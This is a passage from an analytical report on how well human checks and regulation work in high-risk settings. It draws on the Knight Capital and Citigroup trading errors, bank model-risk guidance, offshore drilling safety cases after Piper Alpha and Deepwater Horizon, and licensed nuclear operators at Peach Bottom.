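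The eighth server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg had counted the shares it traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter elsewhere in the program without retesting the function. An order that reached the eighth server with the setting on would therefore generate new orders endlessly.

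At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began emailing a group of Knight staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these messages before the market opened at 9:30, and nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't review such messages when they arrived.

In about 45 minutes after the market opened, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of other shares that it had to buy back. It lost over $460 million.

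Senior staff could see the positions building up as soon as the market opened. The account holding them had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limits, gave no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. The technology team looked for the fault while the router was still running. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made those servers malfunction like the eighth.

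Knight's staff noticed the error and were technically able to disconnect the router, but they had no instructions on when to do so and didn't know the cause. The SEC concluded that they needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Such guidance makes the operator's task much easier, because she only has to recognise that something is badly wrong and can find out why afterwards.

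The chief executive had signed the yearly certificate in March, but he certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when he should have certified that the controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting mistake and that he believed he was certifying compliance, but still treated the certificate as a violation. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar mistake.

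Correct wording in the certificate would not have protected Knight, because the reviews behind it never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The first assessment mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. Staff disagreed about whether some later reviews required them to evaluate the controls or just identify them, and they spent considerable time correcting the written list before evaluating anything. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks lost nearly $7.5 million by trading on test data left over from a weekend exercise. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether others could send erroneous orders.

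Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Ten years later, Citigroup had most of what Knight lacked, including automatic blocks, warnings and two monitoring teams. On the morning of a British bank holiday, one of its traders wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how the trader entered 58 million as the number of units instead of the value. At about $7,684 a unit, this created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

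The trader did check the size, but in a field that normally showed the units multiplied by the index price. The price feed was down, so the system used minus one as the price and the field displayed −58,000,000, about the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. Most were soft blocks, which the trader dismissed all at once without reading to the end. The warning about the size of the whole basket was at the bottom, and because of the missing price it showed only that the system could not find the value. The last screen before execution displayed the correct remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

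The hard blocks had already stopped $248 billion of the order, and another $7 billion failed because of missing data and closed markets. A trading algorithm began selling the remaining $189 billion in small slices meant to last all day, while further automatic controls suspended orders worth $163 billion. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in about 14 minutes. An index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

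The team that normally monitored these trades was on scheduled leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about oversized orders. The desk's staff called other trading desks and checked newswires to find out why the market was falling. A separate risk team's system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The risk team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

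The trader found the mistake by accident while checking that a junior colleague had booked a related trade. The trader saw a large and growing negative position where there should have been a positive one, and cancelled the order after several attempts.

The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million, each after a 30% discount for settling.

### Which human checks changed the result

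The table applies the yardstick from the loan example to both cases.

| Human check | Error reached the person | Person noticed | Result changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight: chief executive's certificate | No | No | No |
| Knight: warning emails | Yes | No | No |
| Knight: staff watching positions and servers | Yes | Yes, but not the cause | For the worse |
| Citigroup: trader's warnings and confirmation | Yes | No | No |
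| Citigroup: covering desk | Yes | Only the falling market | No |
| Citigroup: separate risk team | 8 of 234 alerts | Yes, too late | No |
| Citigroup: trader reviewing positions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only one of the seven checks helped. Citigroup's hard blocks and suspensions stopped about 93% of the mistaken order by value, although some suspended orders had already partly traded. The trader stopped most of the rest. RTS 6 adds an independent team because a trader might hide or overlook a problem, but that team did not help that morning.

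Citigroup had reason to know that its pop-up warnings to traders were a formality. In August 2020 its internal auditors reported that nobody was monitoring whether traders in its European business were appropriately overriding soft blocks, which are warnings a trader can dismiss. That November a trader dismissed a warning about price limits on an order that was going wrong, and explained that traders saw the pop-up frequently. People who routinely get harmless warnings learn to click through them, so adding more warnings makes them less likely to notice the one that matters.

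The automatic limits worked better, but they depended on people having set them properly. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013. The London desk had none, and the FCA found that one would have stopped the entire order. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, staff loosened the control that suspends trading in a share after a sharp price move, raising the trigger from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed the new level for two years. Traders on another Citigroup system changed a limit about 985 times in little over a year without the approval required by the bank's policy, because they didn't know they needed it.

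The most useful human work in trading therefore happens before the market opens, when people set the limits and test whether they hold. Tight limits also block genuine large orders, so traders will always have reasons to ask for looser ones, and someone has to be able to refuse. A yearly review could do this job if it covered the right questions. Knight's review did not, and Citigroup tested its systems one at a time, so it never followed a bad order through all of them.

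These two cases overstate how often human checks fail, because regulators publish long orders about disasters, while an error that a risk officer stops leaves no public record. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covers more firms in less detail. Global Trading's *FCA flags gaps in algo governance, testing and surveillance* reports that the FCA sampled ten firms that trade with their own money and found better self-assessment documents than in 2018, but material weaknesses in compliance oversight, testing and surveillance for market abuse. Some box-ticking would produce this combination of better documents and weak testing. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) adds that it used attestations, which are written confirmations from a firm, to make sure that two of the firms made progress.

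### Effective challenge in American banks

American bank supervisors call the job of questioning a system's design and limits "effective challenge". They apply the term to models, meaning complex quantitative methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates. The loan-screening system in the earlier example is one such model. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines effective challenge as critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate a model's risks and get it changed where necessary. These experts need enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the organisation to bring about changes.

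This rule defines a role by the abilities it requires and specifies no job title or headcount. An inspector could test compliance by asking which models the bank had changed or withdrawn because of a challenge. A bank whose experts had never prompted a change would need to explain why, although the reason might be that its models were good.

The guidance also recommends comparing a model's outputs with what later happened, which would be a stronger check than a signature. For refused loans, the lender would again have to lend to a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse.

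On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced guidance from 2011 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued as letter SR 26-2. They expect the new version to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They say supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but may still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law. In their view, the quality of a validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the bank organises its risk department.

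The revision leaves out generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. A footnote explains that it does so because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI models, such as a conventional machine-learning system that scores loan applicants. If a bank replaced that system with an AI agent that read the applications and decided whom to approve, the guidance would no longer apply, and the bank would have to choose controls through its general risk management. In April, KPMG's *Model risk management* (2026) reported that the regulators intended to ask for information about generative and agentic AI. In July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

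## Offshore drilling: British safety cases and American detailed rules

Since 1992, British law has deliberately left offshore oil companies to devise their own safety controls, as American banks must for AI agents. Unlike the banks, an oil company must first persuade a regulator, in a safety case, that its controls are good enough before it may run a platform. The United States relied on detailed equipment rules and inspectors with a checklist until the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, and then also required companies to have a safety plan. Some developers of advanced AI models have since adopted the safety case.

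### From detailed rules to safety cases

Britain tried detailed rules first. Paterson (2011), in *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore*, traces them to the sinking of the drilling rig Sea Gem in December 1965, which killed 13 men. An inquiry recommended a statutory code with real penalties, Parliament passed an Act in 1971, and officials issued eleven sets of regulations between 1972 and 1980. The regulations couldn't keep up with the industry. Those on well control (keeping oil and gas from bursting out of a well) came last, when some of the largest North Sea fields had been producing for about four years.

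The 1971 Act also contained a role rule. Each installation had to have a manager with general responsibility for safety, health and welfare on board, as Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp explain in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*

Onshore, British law moved away from detailed rules. A government committee concluded in 1972 that Britain had too much safety law, and that it encouraged people to think of safety as the government's job. A 1974 Act therefore gave employers a general duty to protect their workers as far as reasonably practicable, and created the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) to enforce it. Offshore, the detailed rules stayed in force alongside the new duty, and the Department of Energy enforced both while issuing drilling licences.

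On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform restarted a pump on which maintenance was unfinished. The platform had a permit system to prevent this, but it failed at a shift handover. Gas escaped and exploded, knocking out emergency systems such as fire control. Two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil and gas into the shared pipelines, which fed the fire. The disaster killed 167 men. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, found that the installation manager took "no initiative in an attempt to save life".

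The law had put a named person in charge with the authority to act, but he did nothing useful with it. The detailed rules worked no better. Government inspectors had visited in June 1987 and again in June 1988, weeks before the explosion, and Cullen judged their inspections "superficial to the point of being of little use". He thought detailed rules encouraged companies to comply with each rule instead of assessing the dangers of their own platform. They were also poorly suited to the risks that arise when several components interact, as happened on Piper Alpha.

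Cullen made 106 recommendations in 1990, and the government accepted all of them. HSE took over safety regulation from the Department of Energy, which ended the conflict between licensing and safety. Regulations in 1992 required a safety case for every installation, and between 1995 and 1998 the government replaced the old detailed rules with ones that mostly set goals.

### How a safety case works

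On a platform with a gas compressor close to the living quarters, for example, the company first identifies every hazard that could cause a major accident. The current definition of a major accident covers fires, explosions, loss of well control, serious structural damage, failures of divers' life support, and any other work accident that kills or seriously injures five or more people. The company would therefore include a gas leak from the compressor but not the risk of a worker dropping a spanner on his foot.

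The company then sets out its controls. For the compressor, these might be gas detectors, valves that shut off the gas automatically, a blast wall and a protected escape route. Each important control needs a performance standard that specifies what it must do, how reliably it must work and whether it will survive the accident. Piper Alpha showed the need for the last requirement, because the first explosion there destroyed equipment meant for dealing with fires.

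The company must then argue that the remaining risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. This means it must keep reducing risk until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. *Lessons from the North Sea*, a critique by the American law professor Steinzor (2011), gives the numbers in HSE's guidance at the time. A worker's risk of death could not exceed 1 in 1,000 a year, and companies compared the cost of a safety measure with a benchmark of about £6 million for each death it would probably prevent, six times the £1 million at which the guidance valued a life.

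If 100 people on a platform all faced a risk at the 1-in-1,000 limit, one death would be expected every ten years. The limit is therefore only a maximum, and most of the risk reduction has to come from applying ALARP. Suppose, with invented figures, that a £4 million blast wall would prevent one death over the platform's remaining life. That is below the benchmark, so the company should build the wall. Moving the compressor to a separate platform might cost £60 million and prevent 1.2 deaths. At £50 million per death prevented, the company can argue that the cost is grossly disproportionate.

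The answer depends on estimates of how often the compressor will leak, how often the gas will ignite and how many people will be nearby. Engineers call this calculation quantified risk assessment, and many companies at first hired consultants to do it. Under 2006 guidance, they were to reserve it for serious and complex risks and have their own managers lead risk assessment. ALARP is an outcome duty, but it has no fixed target like the imaginary bank's 2% limit on wrongful refusals. It has the advantage of tightening by itself. If a better gas detector becomes cheap, a company that could reasonably do without it last year may have to install it now.

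The company must set up a scheme under which an independent person examines and tests its controls. *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015) require the scheme to cover the kind and frequency of testing and to provide for records of the findings, the repairs the independent person recommended and the repairs the company made. The scheme must also specify how that information reaches a suitable level of management.

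The company sends the finished case to the regulator, whose specialists in fields such as structures, electrical systems and human factors look for weaknesses. They discuss their concerns with the company and, if necessary, raise them formally. Operating the platform before the regulator has accepted the case is a criminal offence, according to HSE's *Post Implementation Review* (2020). The regulations also require the company to follow the procedures in its own case, and Paterson notes that a breach could bring criminal liability. The Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals imposed no such duty.

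Under the 1992 rules, the company resubmitted its case every three years. Since 2005, one case has lasted for the life of the installation, but the regulator must accept any material change, such as a second compressor, before the company makes it. The company must also review the case thoroughly at least every five years and send the regulator a summary. *Thorough Reviews*, an HSE guidance page, says the review should give workers, the company and the regulator confidence that the case is still "fundamentally sound".

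### Whether the British regime reduced risk

In *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), published before the transition to the new regime had finished, HSE predicted a fall of about 70% in the risk of death. It based this on 13 safety cases, covering about 8% of the offshore workforce, that contained enough data to compare risk before and after the planned improvements. The expected number of deaths on these installations fell from 4 a year to 1.19. On one steel platform dating from 1978, the estimated annual risk of death for a continuously exposed person fell from about 1 in 260 to 1 in 1,200.

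These figures are forecasts rather than counts of actual deaths, and they come from the companies and their contractors, who wanted HSE to accept their cases. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the improvement, and their owners were already modifying them heavily, partly for commercial reasons. HSE thought the regulations alone were unlikely to have caused the fall.

The cost figures are firmer, though they have the same attribution problem. Researchers from Aberdeen University estimated that the industry would spend between £1.19 billion and £1.36 billion on complying with the safety case regulations by the end of 1995. This was about half of its total safety spending in response to Piper Alpha and Cullen's report, which was £2.3 billion to £2.6 billion. Many companies told the researchers that they found it difficult to separate spending on the regulations from the rest.

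The researchers also interviewed managers at 21 companies. Nine companies said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, while ten of the other twelve gave more credit to Cullen's report. These answers are hard to interpret, since a company that overhauled its procedures in 1991 may have done so because it knew the regulations were coming.

HSE's records of its assessments are better evidence that its questions had some effect. By March 1995 its assessors had raised 13 issues that a company had to resolve before they would accept its safety case, and 575 that might prevent acceptance. Companies' responses included installing or modifying equipment and improving the fire protection on escape routes. HSE didn't estimate how many lives these changes saved.

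Acheampong and colleagues studied accidental releases of oil and gas between 1995 and 2011. Releases are a sensible measure because they can lead to another Piper Alpha and are common enough to count; HSE's database holds 4,294 for 1992 to 2012. The researchers grouped installations by type, age, water depth and part of the North Sea, and modelled the number of releases in each group, allowing for the number of installations in it. They reasoned that if the regime was making companies reduce risk continuously, releases should keep falling after these adjustments.

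Releases fell by 3.2% a year in one version of the model and 3.6% in another, which compounds to slightly more than 40% over the period. The researchers report a total fall of 21%, but they appear to have misread a fall of 0.21 releases per group each year as a percentage.

The decline is less certain than it looks. When the researchers added the price of oil, which rose steeply over these years, the estimated trend shrank to under 1% a year in one model and grew to about 5% in the other, and neither figure was statistically significant. The timing is awkward too. When they estimated each year separately, the adjusted rate in 2004 was about the same as in 1995, and most of the fall came between 2005 and 2008. (The estimate for 2011 is almost five times the 1995 level, which probably reflects a problem with the data.)

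A flat decade followed by a sudden improvement doesn't fit a regime that steadily reduced risk from 1992. Perhaps safety cases reduced risk mostly before 1995, when companies made the obvious repairs, but the study can't show this because it has no figures from before the regulations. The later fall coincides with inspections by HSE, which had noticed that platforms were deteriorating. In the years up to 2007, its inspectors examined how companies maintained safety equipment on about 100 installations. According to Paterson, they found that some companies struggled to track which equipment was defective or overdue for maintenance, and that the condition of pipes and valves was declining. The main structures and the main barriers containing oil and gas were in reasonable order.

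Those inspections plausibly caused the fall in releases, but this is unproven. The revised regulations of 2005 and companies' higher income from expensive oil are other possible causes. If the inspections were the cause, accepting a safety case was not enough, and someone also had to inspect the valves in person.

The 2020 review adds little on this point. HSE had to assess the 2015 regulations, which added European requirements to the existing regime, and it concentrated on the transition. Moving 320 installations to the new rules cost companies about £43 million. *Post Implementation Review* (Burger, 2019) sets out the evidence and asks whether the regime had reduced the risk of major accidents. HSE answered with an opinion survey on whether a safety case was the most effective way to manage those risks. Twenty of 21 industry respondents agreed that it was, as did 12 of 14 workers' safety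 representatives and 13 of 14 inspectors.

People who have spent their careers on safety cases may be inclined to approve of them, but the safety representatives had the least reason of anyone surveyed to flatter the system, and none of them disagreed. Most respondents thought the 2015 changes had maintained protection but not improved it.

### American rules and the Deepwater Horizon

Until 2010, the US Minerals Management Service regulated offshore safety while also leasing out the seabed and collecting the revenue, a conflict of interest much like the one at Britain's Department of Energy. The American rules specified equipment and tests, such as the kind of valves a rig needed to seal a well in an emergency and how often the crew had to test them. Inspectors flew out with a checklist of "potential incidents of noncompliance". Each item cited a regulation and listed the penalty, which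 could be a warning or a shutdown of either a piece of equipment or the whole facility.

With the checklist, two inspectors should reach the same verdict on the same valve, and a company knows in advance what they will look for. It also requires few staff, which suited the agency. Steinzor puts the number of inspectors after the disaster at 55 to 60 for about 3,500 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico. But inspectors using the checklist find only the problems that somebody has already written down.

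On 20 April 2010 the crew of the Deepwater Horizon was preparing to leave a well it had drilled for BP. They ran a test that lowers the pressure inside the well to see whether oil and gas flow in. The readings showed pressure that a sealed well should not have had. The crew and BP's supervisors on the rig discussed the readings, accepted a harmless explanation, and began pumping in seawater to replace the heavy fluid that held back the oil and gas. The well blew out, the emergency valves failed to seal it, and an explosion killed 11 workers. About 4.9 million barrels of oil flowed into the sea.

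Federal rules did not require that test or explain how to interpret it. An inspector had visited the rig on 1 April and recorded no violations. Several qualified people noticed the warning but explained it away, so the error was not stopped. A rule requiring a competent person on the rig would have changed nothing, because competent people were already there.

President Obama's National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill compared American and European accident rates in *Safety is not proprietary*, a chapter of its report. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report—2*, the comparison used three sources of data on deaths per hour worked. European work was five times safer than American work from 2004 to 2009 in the drilling contractors' association's figures, and nearly four times safer than North American work in oil producers' figures for the same period. In regulators'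 figures for 2007 to 2009, the US death rate was eight times Europe's. The commission also observed that many of the same companies operate in both places, according to Petroleum News.

That last point is the best argument that regulation explains the gap, because it rules out the idea that Europe simply had better companies. But the work differs, since the Gulf has thousands of mostly small facilities, while North Sea crews tend to live on large platforms. The figures also mostly reflect accidents that kill one or two people, such as falls and lifting accidents, so they are weak evidence about the rare disasters that safety cases exist to prevent. And "Europe" includes Norway, which sets goals for companies but doesn't use the British system of accepted safety cases. The comparison therefore supports goal-based regulation in general more than it supports the British version.

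### The plan that the United States added

In October 2010 the US government issued a rule on Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS), which companies had to follow from November 2011. It made compulsory a programme that the industry's trade association had published as voluntary guidance in the 1990s. Each company must analyse its hazards, write operating procedures, train its staff, control changes to equipment and procedures, investigate incidents and audit the whole programme. The rule is management-based, and the old equipment rules and inspections continue alongside it.

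| | US detailed rules | SEMS | British safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the controls | Mostly the regulator | The company, on topics the rule lists | Mostly the company |
| What the company must achieve | Compliance with each rule | A programme that it follows and audits | Risk as low as reasonably practicable |
| Regulator's approval before work starts | Permits for each well | None for the programme | Acceptance of the whole case |
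| Main check afterwards | Checklist inspections | Audits, with reports to the regulator | Inspections against the company's own case |

Without advance approval, a company can run a weak SEMS programme for some time before an auditor sees it. The auditor can also confirm that the company analysed its hazards without asking whether it should have spent more on reducing them. SEMS has no equivalent of ALARP that would make this a legal question.

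A 2013 revision moved towards rules about roles. It gave every offshore worker the authority to stop dangerous work, required companies to make clear who has the final say on each facility, and required accredited outside bodies to lead the audits. The authority to stop work might have helped on the Deepwater Horizon, but only if someone had distrusted the explanation enough to use it.

There is little evidence that SEMS has reduced accidents. The government halted deepwater drilling for some months after the disaster and introduced new equipment rules at about the same time, and drilling activity later fell when the oil price collapsed. A simple comparison of accidents before and after 2011 therefore proves little. In 2012, a committee of the US National Academies advised against judging these programmes by checklist alone. It recommended combining inspections with audits, performance indicators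 and a way for whistleblowers to report problems.

### When the safety case is paperwork

The worst known failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, shortly after refuelling in flight. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe. The danger had been in the design for decades, and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft with the Ministry of Defence.

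Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who reviewed the accident for the government, reported in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and should have caught the danger. It listed a fire in that part of the aircraft as a hazard but treated it as improbable. BAE handed over its work with about 40% of the hazards still open and another 30% unclassified. The ministry's independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, raised no effective objection. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, which led people to treat the safety case as paperwork to complete.

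Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents, argued in 2011 that this risk is built into the method. Someone whose task is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is safe and give less weight to the rest. In traditional hazard analysis, the engineer instead looks for ways the system could cause harm. Leveson also complained that advocates had produced very little evidence that safety cases work, and the British evaluations do not really contradict her.

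A defender of the offshore regime can reply that it employs outside assessors to challenge companies' safety cases. BAE's customer was also the aircraft's operator, and no outside regulator could refuse to let the Nimrod fly. HSE can keep a platform shut, and its assessors did challenge the cases, raising 588 serious queries by March 1995. HSE also argued that companies did more thorough work because they knew it would probe their cases. One manager told the Aberdeen researchers that the regulations "forced us to go back to first principles".

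This reply is good but limited, because the assessor mostly works from what the company has written, and Paterson stresses that the industry knows far more about its technology than any regulator. An assessor may spot a weak argument and still miss a hazard that nobody mentioned. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, and to have organisations write their own instead of buying them from consultants. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that the writers would begin by looking for danger.

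### Whether the method travels

Steinzor's main objection is that safety cases need a strong regulator. She estimated that the United States would have to increase its number of inspectors "by orders of magnitude" to run even a minimally effective safety case regime, and thought Congress unlikely to pay for them. Without them, a company could get official approval for a document that nobody had examined properly, which is arguably worse than no approval.

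She also complains that the 1-in-1,000 limit tolerates more risk than comparable American law does. Her summary says that companies need spend no more than about $1.5 million to save a life, but this overstates her case because it leaves out the sixfold multiplier that she describes later in the article. Her complaint about secrecy is stronger. Only company officials, consultants, regulators and, in limited circumstances, a workers' representative may see a complete safety case. Outsiders such as insurers and campaign groups, who might notice problems that its writers missed, therefore can't challenge it.

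Secrecy can also slow down learning. In *Macondo and the Presidential Commission*, Fitzsimmons criticised HSE because an "eerily similar" incident in the North Sea, four months before the Deepwater Horizon blowout, did not become public for eight months.

BP, a British company, had long experience of safety cases in the North Sea. Steinzor asks why, if safety cases create a culture of safety, BP didn't take that culture to the Gulf of Mexico. In 1995, 15 of the 16 oil companies in HSE's evaluation said the regulations were improving their operations abroad. One disaster doesn't prove them wrong, but it suggests that a company's good habits depend on having a regulator nearby who insists on them.

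Paterson, writing for the same symposium, finds Britain's neglected pipes and valves troubling but thinks the regime should be improved instead of abandoned. He also warns against copying it wholesale. Hazards, a campaign magazine on workplace safety, was more critical, reporting that the rate of major injuries offshore almost doubled between 2008/09 and 2009/10, from 106 to 188 per 100,000 workers. Figures this small vary a lot from year to year, so one bad year is weak evidence about a regime.

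The staffing objection also applies to Steinzor's preferred alternative of requiring the best fail-safe technology, training workers to use it and imposing heavy liability. Someone has to check that the technology is there and works, and British inspectors with detailed rules had done this badly on Piper Alpha. Offshore Engineer's *Safety case may be in store for US* reports that William Reilly, the commission's co-chairman, recommended a US safety case to an industry conference and asked oil companies to support $358 million in extra funding for the regulator. Britain partly solves the funding problem by charging companies for the assessment of their safety cases. HSE and its partner agency recovered about £2.6 million this way during the move to the 2015 rules, or roughly £8,000 per installation.

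### The detailed rules return

When Aberdeen University researchers interviewed managers in 1995, the most common fear about the new regime was that it would drift back towards detailed rules. It has done so to some extent. Thompson and Taylor (2018), in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, count 17 regulations in the 1992 version and 41 in the 2015 version. The number of schedules, which list what a case must contain, grew from 8 to 14. A typical safety case is now 800 to 1,000 pages long.

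Safety consultants in Aberdeen ask whether safety cases mainly keep people like them "busy in well-paid jobs". They describe how the documents grow. The case must contain everything an assessor needs, and assessors in more than a dozen specialisms each have a template, so each specialism adds its own detail. Another set of regulations adds room temperatures, windows and lavatories, which have little to do with explosions. Disasters also lead to additions. The European Union responded to the Deepwater Horizon with a directive in 2013, and Britain copied parts of it into its own regime, on which the directive was largely modelled. One addition was a written corporate policy on preventing major accidents, which many companies told HSE duplicated what they already had.

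Kaplow's distinction between rules and standards helps explain this. "As low as reasonably practicable" is a standard, and someone has to interpret it for every valve on every platform. Companies ask what the regulator will accept, the regulator writes guidance, and after twenty years the guidance reads like a rulebook. This becomes a problem when companies write their safety cases to fit the template. Thompson and Taylor see a "tick box" approach taking over and want a shorter safety case built around the most important controls, with links to the technical detail.

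The length of safety cases also makes them hard to use for the people best placed to notice a leak. In a 1995 survey of 1,102 offshore workers, almost a quarter thought a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE. In 2020 HSE reported that cases had become too long and complex to share usefully with the workforce, and one industry respondent wrote that "few people read" them.

Named people still have a part in this system, though a smaller one than in banking. British law has kept the offshore installation manager, and HSE's early evaluation listed the manager's emergency training among the things inspectors should check, which is better than assuming that anyone with the title could handle an emergency. Companies must consult workers' safety representatives when they prepare and revise a case, and must have the independent verifier. But the duty to have an accepted case and follow it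 falls on the company that operates or owns the installation. The safety case regulations do not require anything like the map of responsible executives that a British bank must keep.

The Ministry of Defence went further after the Nimrod review, in which Haddon-Cave criticised individuals by name. It created a new aviation regulator and appointed named officers as duty holders, who answer personally for the risk to life in the aircraft under their command. Duty holders still rely on safety cases, but one person now has to decide whether to believe each case. Offshore, the company chooses the installation manager and judges the manager's competence, and no state examiner tests that judgement before the manager takes charge.

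## Licensed operators in American nuclear control rooms

Only people who have passed an examination and hold a federal licence, or supervised trainees, may work the controls of an American nuclear power station. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees commercial reactors, also sets the minimum crew for each shift. Its staffing rule, section 50.54(m) of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, leaves companies far less choice than the rules for banks, trading firms or oil platforms.

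### The crew and its licences

An operator's licence allows someone to work the controls, and a senior operator's licence also allows them to direct other operators. According to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, a station with all its reactors running needs at least these people on site during every shift:

| Reactors | Control rooms | Senior operators | Operators |
|---|---|---|---|
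| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

Four people around the clock means about 17 employees on a 40-hour week, before anyone goes on holiday, falls ill or trains.

The rule also requires a senior operator to be in the control room whenever a reactor is running, and another licensed person to be at the controls of each reactor that has fuel in it. The senior operator who supervises the movement of fuel in the core may not have any other duties at the time. Few role rules limit workload in this way. A law that requires a credit officer to sign every refusal, for example, usually doesn't limit how many refusals her employer can give her.

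Applicants for a licence take a written examination and an operating test, part of it on a simulator. This is normally one that, as the eCFR defines it, models the plant's own control consoles and lets the crew use the plant's real procedures. Examiners introduce faults and watch how the applicants respond. Once licensed, operators take an operating test every year and a written examination every two years. Under the eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses*, an operator who works fewer than seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts in a quarter must spend 40 hours on shift under supervision before resuming the job. Unlike a British bank's yearly certificate, which records only the firm's opinion that its employee is fit, the operating tests record whether the operator coped with simulated faults such as a leak.

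Much of this system dates from the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The licensed operators on duty believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency pumps. About half the core melted. The NRC adopted the staffing rule in July 1983 so that stations would have enough licensed people for normal operation and emergencies. It also wanted each shift to have a technical advisor, an engineer who could help when events went beyond the crew's training, and later encouraged stations to give that job to a senior operator.

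Extra operators would have seen the same misleading light. The simulators addressed that failure better, because they let a crew practise with misleading instruments.

### Asleep at Peach Bottom

Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania station, had two working reactors that shared a control room. On 24 March 1987 the NRC's regional office received information that operators were sleeping on duty. One reactor was already down for refuelling, and a week later the NRC ordered the owner, Philadelphia Electric, to shut down the other within 36 hours. With one reactor running, the rule required at least two senior operators and three operators on each shift.

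The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) reported that for at least five months, one or more of the control-room staff had at times slept or neglected their duties, particularly between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. They included senior operators and shift supervisors, whose job was to keep the others attentive. Managers above them either knew and condoned it or should have known. Victor Stello, the agency's executive director, told the commissioners in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (1988) that staff had also played video games, read material unrelated to the job and sometimes left the control-room area unattended, breaking even the requirement to be present.

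None of the findings in the notice concerned crew size. An inspector who compared the roster with the table would presumably have found enough names on it, all with valid licences. The examinations would not have helped either, because they test whether an operator can handle a leak when she is rested and knows an examiner is watching, not how she behaves at 3 a.m. after weeks of steady readings. Of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, the operators had causal power and epistemic access but lacked self-control.

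The NRC had already told operators to pay attention in a 1981 circular and a 1985 reminder. It also stations resident inspectors at the plants, but it learned about the sleeping operators from a tip, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed*. A colleague on the night shift can notice what a visiting inspector would probably miss, since people tend to wake up when a visitor arrives. Investigators then confirmed the tip and found how widespread the sleeping was. Murley (1988), who directed the NRC's reactor regulation office, testified that the information pointed to "pervasive" conduct.

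No accident happened during those months, so nobody can say which warnings a drowsy crew would have missed. Alarms might have woken them, and a reactor's main protective systems start automatically.

The NRC proposed a fine of $1.25 million for the company. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed* reports that the NRC also decided to fine 33 present or former operators between $500 and $1,000 each, the first time it had penalised individual operators. The closure must have hurt the company far more than the fines. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reports that the commissioners voted 3–0 in April 1989 to let the station restart. By then the company had sold no electricity from either reactor for two years.

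Before the restart, the company replaced managers from the shift level up to the chief executive, hiring about half of the new ones from outside. It began promoting people for performance instead of seniority, raised the entry standard for operations staff, put a senior licensed manager with a degree on each shift, and redesigned the control panels. Apart from the new shift managers, none of the main changes added people to a shift. The company and the NRC evidently thought the crews had been large enough but badly led.

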